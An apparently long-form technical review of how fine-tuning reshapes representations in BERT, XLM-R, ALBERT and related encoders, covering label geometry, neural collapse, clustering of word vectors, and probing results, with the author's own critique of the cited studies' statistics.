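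Zhou and Srikumar also compared the arrangement of the labels during fine-tuning with that in the base model. At each layer, they correlated the distances between all pairs of labels (136 pairs for 17 tags) with the same distances in the base model. The correlation stayed above 0.5 throughout fine-tuning, even in the upper layers, so labels that were relatively close in the base model tended to stay relatively close. They conclude that fine-tuning changes the upper layers only "slightly".

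That reading is generous, because a correlation of 0.5 means that the old distances account for a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The correlation also ignores any increase shared by all the pairs. If three distances go from 1, 2 and 3 to 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1, although every pair of labels has moved 5 further apart. Fine-tuning can therefore move the labels far apart and still preserve their arrangement. The list contains only distances between labels, so it leaves out any change inside a label's cluster, as Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge.

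### Why separable classes keep moving

Zhou and Srikumar call their findings surprising because, when the labels are linearly separable in the base model, "the learner need not adjust the representation at all".

Even after the head classifies every training text correctly, each step of training with cross-entropy moves the vectors a little further. For two classes, the loss on one text is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. At m = 2 the loss is 0.13, at m = 4.5 it is 0.01, and at m = 10 it is about 0.00005. The loss never reaches zero, and neither does the factor 1 − p_y in the gradient on h.

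The pull is also strongest at the start of training, even if the base model already separates the labels well. The untrained head's rows are random and don't yet match the boundaries between labels. With 17 tags, the head gives the correct tag a probability of about 1/17, so 1 − p_y is about 0.94.

Zhou and Srikumar are partly right, because the loss could fall without any change in the representation. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier is trained on fixed, separable vectors, gradient descent makes its weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the one that gives the widest margin. So if the base model is frozen and its vectors are separable, the head alone could bring the training loss as close to zero as one likes. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient also reaches the layers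 below the head, so we should expect some movement in the representation, but how much of the drop in loss comes from that movement and how much from the head has to be measured.

The late phase is also slow. In the proof by Soudry and colleagues, the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, they would grow by 27% between step 1,000 and step 6,300, which is roughly the end of a run on SST-2. Most of the separation in a short run therefore probably happens early, while the model still misclassifies examples or classifies them with low confidence.

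The proof only partly applies to BERT. It covers linear classifiers trained with plain gradient descent, but BERT is usually trained with Adam, which Soudry and colleagues point out behaves differently. According to *Position* (2026), other researchers have extended the result to a class of deep networks and seen margins grow in small image models after the training error reached zero. BERT falls outside that class, partly because each layer ends by rescaling its vectors to a standard spread. This limits the vectors' length, so the classes have to separate mainly through the directions of their vectors.

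### Neural collapse

If training continues long enough, the movement can approach a very regular end state. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets for 300 to 350 passes, far beyond the point where they made almost no errors on the training images. In the layer just before the classifier, they saw four changes:

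- The vectors of each class closed in on their class average, so the variation within classes shrank toward zero.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally spaced, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two.
- The classifier's rows lined up with the class averages.
- The classifier's choice became the same as picking the nearest class average.

For three classes, the equal spacing puts the averages at the corners of an equilateral triangle. For two classes, the cosine is always −1, whatever the model has learned, because two points lie on opposite sides of their midpoint at equal distances. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves more generally that if the centred averages are about equally long, the mean cosine between them is near −1/(K − 1) for any arrangement. So when a sentiment model seems to satisfy the second property,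 that alone is not evidence of what it has learned.

The gradient on h explains only part of the collapse. In the two-number example, repeating the step never removed the difference in length between reviews. In the theory, weight decay, a penalty on large values, removes such differences. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) treats the vectors h as free variables and applies this penalty to both them and the head. A coordinate that doesn't help classification then only adds to the penalty, so it shrinks to zero. The paper proves that the collapsed, evenly spaced arrangement is the only global minimum. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, although its experiments are on images.

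Fine-tuning is too short for this penalty to shrink the weights much. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a typical weight decay of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by 0.0000005 of its value. Over 6,300 steps, that adds up to about 0.3%.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions for expecting collapse. There should be no more than d + 1 classes for vectors of d numbers, the classes should be equally large, similar inputs should have the same label, and training should continue past zero error toward zero loss. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI meets the first two conditions, since MNLI has only three classes and they are balanced. But training lasts only three passes over the data, far fewer than 300.

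Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested fine-tuned language models directly. They trained BERT-base on MNLI and on CivilComments, a set of online comments marked as toxic or not, and measured

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the vectors around their class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around their common centre. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, used because Σ_B varies in very few directions. If positive reviews were at 0.8 and 1.2 on a line and negative ones at −0.8 and −1.2, the variance within classes would be 0.04, the variance between them 1, and the score 0.02, whereas full collapse would give a score of zero. Hill and colleagues found that collapse did not seem to occur on either dataset within the standard number of training passes.

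The inverse in the formula makes this negative result more informative, because it limits the score to variation in directions along which the class averages differ. The score could be low even if the vectors for reviews of the same class varied greatly with length or topic. If it stays well above zero, the vectors haven't closed in on their class averages even along the few directions that the gradient acts on.

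*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the features of neural collapse begin to appear before the training error reaches zero and then develop gradually. A sentiment model fine-tuned for three passes over its data should therefore show partial collapse, with the classes further apart than in the base model but the examples within each class still varied.

The choice of optimiser also affects collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small image networks about 3,900 times and found signs of collapse with Adam but not with AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient and is the default in popular fine-tuning software. In one network trained on pictures of clothing, AdamW still reduced the within-class score by 97% from its starting value, compared with 99.5% for Adam.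 AdamW mainly prevented the exact symmetry, while most of the grouping by class still occurred.

Pretraining does not produce a comparable collapse when each possible next token is treated as a class. Abrahao examined 14 base decoders and, in all but one of them, attributed 79% to 91% of the variance in a late layer to differences between contexts that lead to the same next token. Wu and Papyan saw partial movement toward collapse as they scaled up small decoders trained on children's stories. A sentiment task with two classes is much more favourable to collapse than next-token prediction, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens of very unequal frequency and many contexts allow more than one continuation.

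### Training texts and unseen texts

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that most of the theory and evidence on collapse concerns the texts or images a model trained on, rather than unseen ones. This matters in fine-tuning because each training text affects the weights through its own loss, while the representation of an unseen text moves only as a side effect of those weight changes.

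Zhou and Srikumar observed the difference in BERT. They ran DirectProbe separately on the training and test examples, listed the distances between labels in each set, and correlated the two lists. For BERT-base, fine-tuning lowered the correlation on all four tasks where they could compute it.

| Task | Train–test correlation before | Train–test correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
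|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.97 | 0.70 | 93.39 | 95.68 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.92 | 0.76 | 89.39 | 94.76 |
| Preposition function | 0.84 | 0.57 | 87.75 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | 0.82 | 0.52 | 74.49 | 81.14 |

The preposition test set has only 457 examples, or about 11 per function label, so the distances measured on it are rough estimates. But the same examples gave a correlation of 0.84 before fine-tuning, so sample size alone can't explain the drop to 0.57.

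Accuracy still rose in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The exception was the 4-layer BERT-small on preposition function, where accuracy fell from 86.26 to 85.08. This model also had the lowest train–test correlation after fine-tuning, 0.44, and Zhou and Srikumar suggest that limiting the divergence might help avoid such drops. The other results give this idea little support. For example, BERT-base had a correlation of only 0.52 on preposition role after fine-tuning, but its accuracy rose by more than 6 points.

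It is better to measure class structure on texts that the model hasn't trained on, because the gaps between classes in the training texts may overstate how well the model separates new texts.

### A few dominant directions

The gradient acts on at most K − 1 directions, so fine-tuning might stretch the latent space along a few of them. Rajaee and Pilehvar studied such stretching in BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned both models for three passes over the training data to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. This task has no classes, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about class structure.

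Isotropy is how evenly a set of vectors spreads over all directions. For each principal direction u of the set, F(u) is the sum of exp(u·vᵢ) over all the vectors vᵢ, and the isotropy score is the smallest F(u) divided by the largest. An even spread gives a score near 1. Fine-tuning raised BERT's score from 0.00001 to 0.004, so its vectors were still spread extremely unevenly. In most layers of the fine-tuned models, the [CLS] vectors were spread less evenly than the token vectors as a whole.

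Fine-tuning also changed the function of the most stretched directions. When Rajaee and Pilehvar centred the base BERT's vectors and removed the 12 most stretched directions, the model's correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.69. The same operation lowered the fine-tuned model's correlation from 0.85 to 0.82. Removing the 700 least stretched of the fine-tuned model's 768 directions left a correlation of 0.83. They infer that the fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few top directions. The figures support the weaker conclusion that the 68 most stretched directions are nearly sufficient for the task, since the model also does almost as well without the top 12.

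In the base models, frequent and rare words occupied different regions of the latent space. After fine-tuning on a task with no output classes, this grouping by frequency had largely disappeared. An old grouping can therefore fade without a grouping by output class replacing it.

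## Clustering word representations without labels

In sentence classification the head reads only the [CLS] vector, so the loss formula does not specify what happens to the vectors of the ordinary words. Durrani and colleagues examined those vectors in a study presented in December 2022 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They grouped each layer's word vectors by distance alone, without using labels, and then checked what the members of each group had in common. They compared the groups with those of the base model, with linguistic categories, and with the task's labels, so the study bears on all three claims about the upper layers.

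### From word vectors to clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, developed the method on a base model. They ran news sentences through BERT and took the vector of every word at every layer. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. Each vector belongs to a word instance, which is one occurrence of a word in one text. "Film" in two reviews gives two instances, which may end up in different clusters.

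The clustering is agglomerative. Every instance starts as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm keeps merging two clusters until a chosen number K remains. Ward's criterion selects the pair to merge. It picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster averages. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members and averages μ_A and μ_B, the increase is

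Δ(A, B) = n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Merging two single words at distance 1 adds 0.5, while merging two clusters of 100 words each, whose averages are also at distance 1, adds 50. The algorithm therefore delays mergers between large clusters, which makes it less likely to produce one giant cluster and hundreds of tiny ones.

Dalvi and colleagues asked three annotators whether such clusters are meaningful to people. The annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer of the base BERT, along with the sentences the words came from, and found a common property in 243 of them (87%). Their agreement on this question was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People are quick to see patterns, so the 87% would be easier to judge next to a figure for random groups of words. Many clusters were finer than grammatical categories. For example,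 one held decimal numbers used as percentages and its closest neighbour held decimals used for sums of money, though a part-of-speech tagger gives both the same tag.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the annotators with an automatic rule: a cluster matches a linguistic category if at least 90% of its words belong to that category. They applied the rule to seven base models with a long list of categories, from word endings to dictionary senses. The share of clusters that matched a category ranged from 44% in XLNet to 72% in XLM-R, with 47% for the BERT model that Durrani and colleagues later used. An unmatched cluster can still be intelligible, such as one that contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with related meanings.

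Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT separately on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. For each task, they ran words from the training data through both the base and fine-tuned models, then grouped the resulting representations into 600 clusters, separately for each layer of each model.

They settled on 600 clusters by trial, as a compromise, after trying two standard methods for choosing K. The elbow method produced many clusters with fewer than five words each, and the silhouette method scored best at only 10 clusters. Using 1,000 clusters gave the same patterns as 600. With 600 clusters and two sentiment classes, each class has to occupy many clusters. Even if every cluster contained words from a single class, this would show only that the layer divides into many small single-class regions, not that each class forms one compact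 group, as in neural collapse.

Ward clustering needs memory proportional to the square of the number of vectors, which limits the method to fairly small datasets. Durrani and colleagues put the memory needed to cluster 250,000 vectors at 400 gigabytes. If they clustered about that many, the average cluster had about 400 instances.

### The overlap rule

Because the algorithm clusters each layer of each model from scratch, cluster 15 in one model has no special relation to cluster 15 in another. Durrani and colleagues match clusters by the words in them. Cluster C₁, with J words, is aligned with a second set of words C₂ if

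( Σ_{w∈C₁} Σ_{w′∈C₂} δ(w, w′) ) / J ≥ θ

where δ(w, w′) is 1 if w and w′ are the same word and 0 otherwise. If each set lists a word only once, the double sum is just the number of words they share, and the left side is the fraction of C₁ that also occurs in C₂. The threshold θ is 0.95. A cluster of 20 words needs 19 of them in the other set, and 18 are not enough.

The fraction depends on which set is C₁. Suppose fine-tuning splits a cluster of 40 words into two clusters of 20. If the new clusters are C₁, each has an overlap of 1 because all its words are in the old cluster. If the old cluster is C₁, its overlap with each new cluster is 0.5, and it aligns with neither. Durrani and colleagues divide by the size of the cluster when they compare clusters with linguistic tags and task labels, but they don't specify which model's cluster is C₁ when they compare models.

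Sajjad and colleagues' formula for the rule divides by the size of the linguistic category. Read literally, it would count a cluster as a noun cluster only if the cluster contained 90% of all nouns. This is probably a notation error, since Dalvi and colleagues describe the 90% as a share of the cluster's own words.

Very small clusters match grammatical categories too easily. A cluster that holds only "bad" and "worse" is 100% adjectives, and a clustering with hundreds of such pairs would seem to follow parts of speech closely. Durrani and colleagues therefore count only clusters with more than five different words (word types). A drawback is that a cluster made up entirely of instances of "the" can never count as aligned, even if fine-tuning leaves it intact.

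### Overlap with the base model

After fine-tuning on SST-2, the models' lower layers shared many clusters with those of their base models. At the embedding layer, 52% of clusters matched in BERT, 46% in XLM-R and 38% in ALBERT. The overlap shrank with depth and had disappeared by the last layers.

The paper's appendix puts the overlap at up to 40% through layer 5 and under 10% above it. It is unclear what these figures measure, because the caption of the corresponding plot describes base models compared with themselves, while the axis labels name a base model and a fine-tuned one. The 40% also seems inconsistent with the 52% for BERT's embedding layer. The downward trend doesn't depend on these figures, but they are a weak basis for exact claims about how much of a layer fine-tuning preserves.

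Durrani and colleagues infer from the incomplete match in the bottom layers that all layers change substantially. Merchant and colleagues' similarity scores suggest otherwise, at least for other tasks. The matching rule may explain much of the discrepancy. Clusters of five or fewer word types cannot match, so the highest possible score is probably below 100%. Ward clustering also merges clusters in thousands of successive steps, so a tiny change in the vectors can alter an early merger and everything that follows from it. A cluster of 20 words no longer aligns if two of them are replaced.

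The same sensitivity affects the upper layers. To estimate how much of the drop there comes from fine-tuning, it would help to know how many clusters match when the vectors have barely moved, for example between two checkpoints late in the same training run. Without that baseline, the overlap supports the claim that the upper layers change most, as RSA and CKA do, but doesn't reliably measure how much they change.

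In XLM-R, some clusters from the base model's higher layers matched clusters in lower layers of the fine-tuned model. Durrani and colleagues infer that the groupings moved down to make room for task-specific ones. That is possible, but if a grouping already spans several layers of the base model, a single cluster in the fine-tuned model will match all of those layers even if nothing moved.

### Overlap with linguistic tags

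A layer that loses its old clusters could still group words by grammar in a new way. To test for this, Durrani and colleagues compared the clusters with four sets of linguistic tags. The 48 part-of-speech tags distinguish, for example, past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. The 73 semantic tags include categories such as months of the year and comparatives. The 22 chunking tags mark the type of phrase a word belongs to and whether it begins that phrase. The 1,272 tags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) describe what a word combines with. One, for example, marks prepositions that take a noun phrase on their right. Nobody had tagged the film reviews by hand, so the researchers trained a BERT-based tagger for each set and used it to tag the reviews.

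The table gives the percentage of clusters, over the whole network, that aligned with a tag before and after fine-tuning on SST-2.

| Model | Part of speech | Semantic | Chunking | CCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 17.6 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 20.6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 11.2 | 17.0 | 21.4 | 15.1 |
| XLM-R, base | 20.6 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 15.1 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 15.2 |
| ALBERT, base | 20.4 | 27.3 | 32.6 | 25.6 |
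| ALBERT, fine-tuned | 4.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 4.1 |

All twelve figures fall. The share of part-of-speech clusters drops by about a third in BERT and by four fifths in ALBERT. The share of chunking clusters in XLM-R drops by only a tenth.

These averages don't show where the loss occurs. In BERT and XLM-R, the lower and middle layers kept their part-of-speech clusters, while the final layers lost most of theirs. In the last layers of the BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment, fewer than 30 of 600 clusters (5%) still aligned with a part of speech. BERT's average is consistent with this. An average fall of 6.4 points across its 13 layers, counting the embedding layer, adds up to 83 points. If the top five layers accounted for all of it, each would have lost about 17 points, enough to take a layer from 21% to 4%. Durrani and colleagues report the same decline for MNLI and hate speech, and for the other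 tag sets.

The taggers make mistakes. The part-of-speech tagger reached an F1 score of 96.8 on its test data. If it mislabels 3.2% of words at random, a cluster of 40 words that all have the same part of speech would fail the 95% rule about 13% of the time. Film reviews and social media posts are probably harder for the tagger than its test data. Tagging errors lower the figures for both the base and fine-tuned models, so they can't explain the difference between them.

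Durrani and colleagues conclude that linguistic knowledge "largely vanishes from the higher layers". The clusters support a narrower statement, namely that words in those layers no longer group by these tags, though a probe might still recover them. Nor does every cluster that fails to match lack linguistic order. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of aligned clusters in the last layer of the base BERT rose from 30% to 50%, with no change in the model at all. (Their 30% is higher than the figures in the table partly because they used news text, 1,000 clusters and a threshold of 90%.)

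### Part-of-speech tagging as the task

The effect of fine-tuning on linguistic structure in the upper layers depends on the task. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned another BERT on part-of-speech tagging and applied the same rule. In the base model, at most 23% of a layer's clusters aligned with a part of speech. After fine-tuning, this rose to about 84%, or roughly 500 of 600 clusters, with most of the change in the top six layers.

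The clearest result in the study is that the number of part-of-speech clusters in the upper layers fell when the task was sentiment and rose when the task was tagging, with the same tags and matching rule in both cases. The upper layers therefore lose linguistic organisation when the output classes are something other than linguistic categories, not as a general effect of fine-tuning. This agrees with Zhou and Srikumar's cross-task experiment.

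This result is also the easiest to predict from the loss function, because a tagger's loss acts directly on every word's final vector. Sentiment classification is a harder test, because its loss affects ordinary words only through [CLS].

### Clusters that follow the label

For sentiment, Durrani and colleagues replaced the linguistic tags with the class of the text in which each word occurred. They count a cluster as positive if at least 95% of its word instances come from texts labeled positive, negative if at least 95% come from texts labeled negative, and neutral otherwise. The papers call the positive and negative clusters "polarity concepts." "Label-aligned clusters" is a plainer name, since such clusters can arise for any set of classes.

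Each occurrence of a word is a separate instance and takes the label of the text it appears in. In "The film is a delight", labeled positive, "the", "film" and "delight" all count as positive instances. If "film" also occurs in a negative review, that instance counts as negative. A cluster can therefore be label-aligned even if none of its words express sentiment.

In the base models, every cluster in every layer was neutral. After fine-tuning on SST-2, label-aligned clusters appeared in the final layers of all three models. The same happened with toxic and non-toxic posts in the hate speech models, but not in the MNLI models.

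One of the easily recognised hate speech clusters, in layer 10 of the fine-tuned BERT, consists of slurs, most of them aimed at ethnic and religious groups. Slurs resemble one another in meaning and occur mostly in toxic posts, so a layer could produce this cluster by grouping words either by meaning or by label. A cluster of everyday words drawn almost entirely from toxic posts would be better evidence of grouping by label, but the counts don't separate the two kinds of cluster. The model may group slurs because it has learned a list of trigger words, but to group everyday words this way it would have to use the text around them. Durrani and colleagues favour the trigger-word explanation, partly because adding words from these clusters to a text often flips the prediction.

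Label-aligned clusters also appear among the vectors of ordinary words in layer 12, the final layer, even though with the usual head the loss sends no gradient directly to those vectors. The clusters probably come from layer 11, where ordinary words do receive a gradient. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a grouping that forms in layer 11 can carry over into layer 12. Ordinary words can also pick up class information by attending to [CLS] or to one another. The study doesn't separate these routes.

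Negative clusters dominated the last two layers of BERT, while positive ones were more frequent in ALBERT. Durrani and colleagues ran all three sentiment models on 37,000 random sentences to see whether this difference reflected a bias in the predictions. BERT called 69.5% of the sentences negative, XLM-R 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%. This ranking is loosely consistent with such a bias, but ALBERT predicted mostly negative despite having more positive clusters, and three models are too few to establish a correlation.

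A surplus of negative clusters could mean only that the vectors of words from negative reviews are more spread out in that layer. With K fixed at 600, Ward's method divides a group of widely spread vectors into more clusters than an equally large group of tightly packed ones.

### Why ALBERT shifts from layer 3

ALBERT differed from BERT and XLM-R in every comparison. Only its first two or three layers still overlapped with the base model, and its part-of-speech clusters remained only in the first two. Label-aligned clusters appeared from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT, but in the final layers of the other two models.

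Durrani and colleagues attribute this to ALBERT's shared weights. Any update that pushes words toward their class near the output also acts on them near the input. They write that ALBERT has "less of a luxury to preserve previous knowledge".

Results from the base model give this explanation some support. Sajjad and colleagues found that the mix of linguistic categories changed less from layer to layer in the base ALBERT than in the other models, and they also pointed to the shared weights. But ALBERT differs from BERT in other ways too, such as its pretraining tasks, so a cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether their layers share weights.

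The depth of the shift probably also depends on the task and the tokens. In a 24-layer ALBERT fine-tuned on a small entailment dataset, Phang and colleagues saw the [CLS] vector leave its early state only after about layer 10. But for sentiment words in the 12-layer ALBERT, the change covers ten of the twelve layers, so "upper layers" is the wrong description. The usual division between a preserved lower half and a task-specific upper half seems to require layers that can change separately.

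### How often chance would produce such a cluster

With 600 clusters in each layer, a few might pass the 95% test by luck. Suppose that 56% of all word instances come from positive texts and that the instances in a cluster are independent draws. (The paper doesn't report the real share, which can also differ from the share of positive texts if one class has longer texts.) The number of positive instances in a cluster of n then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least m is

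P = Σ_{k=m}^{n} C(n, k) · 0.56ᵏ · 0.44ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances out of n.

| Instances in cluster | Positive instances needed | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 in 100 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 40 | 38 | 4 in 100 million |

Under these assumptions, a cluster of 40 would almost never pass by chance. Even if the share were 60% instead of 56%, the probability would be only 5 in 10 million.

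Small clusters are more likely to align with a label by chance. The minimum of six word types allows a cluster of six instances, which would be all positive about 3% of the time and all negative about 0.7% of the time. If all 600 clusters in a layer were this small, about 23 would align by chance. The base models had no label-aligned clusters, which suggests that few clusters were so small.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all the words in a text share its label. Suppose the 40 instances come from eight reviews, with five words from each. If one review is negative, only 35 instances are positive, which is too few, so all eight reviews must be positive. The chance of that is 0.56⁸, or about 1%, which is more than 200,000 times the figure for 40 independent words. The paper doesn't give the number of different texts in a cluster, which matters as much as the number of words.

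Words also carry sentiment of their own. If a cluster contained 40 words of praise, each with a 90% chance of coming from a positive text, it would pass the test about 22% of the time, even in a model that had never been trained on labels.

### The base model as a control

The base model serves as a control for much of this. Durrani and colleagues clustered the same kind of vectors from the base model, using the same texts, labels, K and threshold. If words of praise or words from a shared text were enough to produce label-aligned clusters, some should have appeared before fine-tuning. None did, so the clusters must come from something that fine-tuning changed.

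The base model had no label-aligned clusters, but its clusters may still have been related to sentiment. A cluster with 36 positive instances out of 40 counts as neutral, and fine-tuning would need to replace only two of its negative instances with positive ones to make it label-aligned. The increase from zero may therefore exaggerate the change, although Durrani and colleagues found the same patterns at higher and lower thresholds. Comparing the average share of the majority class in each cluster before and after fine-tuning would measure the change without a threshold.

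Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes the words within a text more alike. Clusters would then gather words by text, and since each text has one label, they would be label-aligned even if texts were not grouped by class. The effect would be absent from the base model, so the control can't exclude it, but the size of the clusters makes it unlikely as a full explanation. For a cluster of 400 instances made up of 20 whole reviews of 20 words each to be label-aligned, at least 19 of the reviews would have to share a label. For positive reviews, the chance of that is again 1.5 in 10,000. In a layer with many large label-aligned clusters, texts of the same class must therefore have come together. One could check this directly by keeping the clusters fixed, shuffling the labels among the texts and counting the label-aligned clusters again.

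Durrani and colleagues clustered words from the training data, so some of the grouping could reflect memorised labels. Comparison with the base model can't rule this out, because only the fine-tuned model had trained on those labels. Shuffling the labels after training wouldn't detect it either, because the clusters really would follow the labels, but only for texts the model had already seen. The gap that Zhou and Srikumar found between training and test texts gives some empirical reason to suspect memorisation. Running the same clustering on unseen reviews would test for it without any new training.

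## What probes still find in the upper layers

When Durrani and colleagues clustered the vectors of words in film reviews, fewer than 5% of the clusters in the last layers of a sentiment-tuned BERT still matched a part of speech. A probe might still recover the part-of-speech tags from those vectors. Four studies from 2020 and 2021 ran probes on fine-tuned encoders, and their results range from almost no loss in performance to a collapse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models tested and the layers available to each probe.

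### Edge probes, structural probes and control tasks

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probes. An edge probe is a small neural network that predicts a label for one or two marked stretches of a sentence from their vectors. In "Mary pushed John", it might receive the vectors of "pushed" and "Mary" and have to predict that Mary did the pushing. The probe receives no vectors from outside the marked stretches, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from the vectors it is given.

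Tenney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe input, both of which give the probe access to layers below the top one. One joins each token's top-layer vector to its embedding-layer vector, and the other is a learned weighted sum of all the layers. For the pretrained BERT-base, the weighted sum gave the better average F1 score, 86.3 compared with 84.8. They attribute this to the intermediate layers containing the most relevant information.

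A structural probe looks for a sentence's whole dependency tree. In "The film delights critics", "film" and "critics" both depend on "delights", and "the" depends on "film", so the path from "the" to "critics" has three steps. The probe learns one matrix B such that, for the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between the words in the tree

A second version uses ‖Bhᵢ‖² to predict how far a word is below the root. Because B is learned, the probe can stretch the directions that matter for syntax and discard the rest.

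A probe with enough capacity may score well by memorising which tag goes with which word. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. "Walk", for example, might be tagged as a determiner wherever it occurs. Because the tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Researchers still use this check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that when selectivity is low, one can't tell what the probe has picked up on.

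Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity can mislead partly because the score on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. A representation can contain the word's identity, which is all a probe needs to look up a random tag.

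Memorisation is less of a worry when researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. The same kind of probe is used on both, so its capacity can't explain a difference in scores unless fine-tuning has made the words themselves easier or harder to identify.

### Small losses in BERT

Merchant and colleagues ran edge probes on the BERT models they had fine-tuned on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. They also probed two baselines, the context-free output of the embedding layer and a BERT with random weights. The table gives the F1 score for the base model and the difference from that score for each fine-tuned model and baseline.

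| Probe task | Base BERT | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Random BERT | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 | −8.99 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 | −24.13 |
| Dependency type | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −18.19 | −15.57 |
| Entity type | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −9.97 | −6.56 |
| Semantic role | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 | −13.57 |
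| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −6.15 | −5.82 |
| Properties of participants | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −12.21 | −6.56 |
| Relation between expressions | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 | −20.68 |

Fine-tuning changes most scores by less than one point, while the baselines fall by 6 to 41 points. The one large gain is for the parser, which improved on phrase types, a closely related kind of syntax. The parser lost a little on the more semantic tasks at the bottom of the table.

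Merchant and colleagues describe the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was ±0.7. Most are, but six of the 24 are more than twice that size. The losses are easier to judge as a share of what context adds over embeddings alone than as F1 points. Context adds 13.57 points on semantic roles, and fine-tuning on SQuAD removed 2.90 of them, or 21%. For part of speech, it removed 17%. Fine-tuning on MNLI removed only 2% to 3% on the same two tasks. BERT therefore kept most of the linguistic information in every case, but the loss after SQuAD is larger than it looks from the F1 scores alone.

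These figures are weak evidence about the top layers in particular. Merchant and colleagues followed the procedure of Tenney and colleagues, in which the probe can also use lower layers. If the top layer no longer encoded a word's part of speech but the layers beneath still did, the score might hardly have changed.

Their structural probes are more informative here because they ran one on each layer. In the parser, the syntax tree became easier to recover from layer 5 upward. In the MNLI and SQuAD models it became slightly harder to recover, mainly at the final layer. Measures that require a definite answer, such as which word is the root or which pairs of words are linked, fell more than the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. So the top layers of these two models still represent the tree, but somewhat less precisely. Neither model was trained on sentiment or hate speech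 detection, the tasks where the clusters followed the labels.

### Larger losses in RoBERTa and XLNet

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on SST-2 (sentiment classification), MNLI, QNLI, RTE, MRPC and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are). They then trained a separate linear probe on each layer for part of speech, semantic tags and chunking.

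Probes on fine-tuned BERT did as well as probes on the base model up to layer 9. Above that, accuracy fell, most of all for SST-2 and QNLI. For MNLI, the decline started earlier, between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall as early as layer 5, and it fell much further than in BERT, by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

After fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC or STS-B, the higher layers kept their linguistic information. The 2021 study suggests that these tasks depend more on that information. But these three tasks also have the least training data, and a model may change less when it trains on fewer examples.

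In the same study, Durrani and colleagues also pooled the neurons from all 13 layers, 768 per layer, into one set of 9,984. They trained a linear probe on the full set, which gave each neuron a weight for each tag. They then ranked the neurons by these weights and trained new probes on only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked 5%, about 500 neurons. The table shows how accurately these new probes predicted part of speech.

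| Model | Highest-ranked 5% | Lowest-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 95.9 | 94.2 |
| BERT, QNLI | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| RoBERTa, base | 96.7 | 95.3 |
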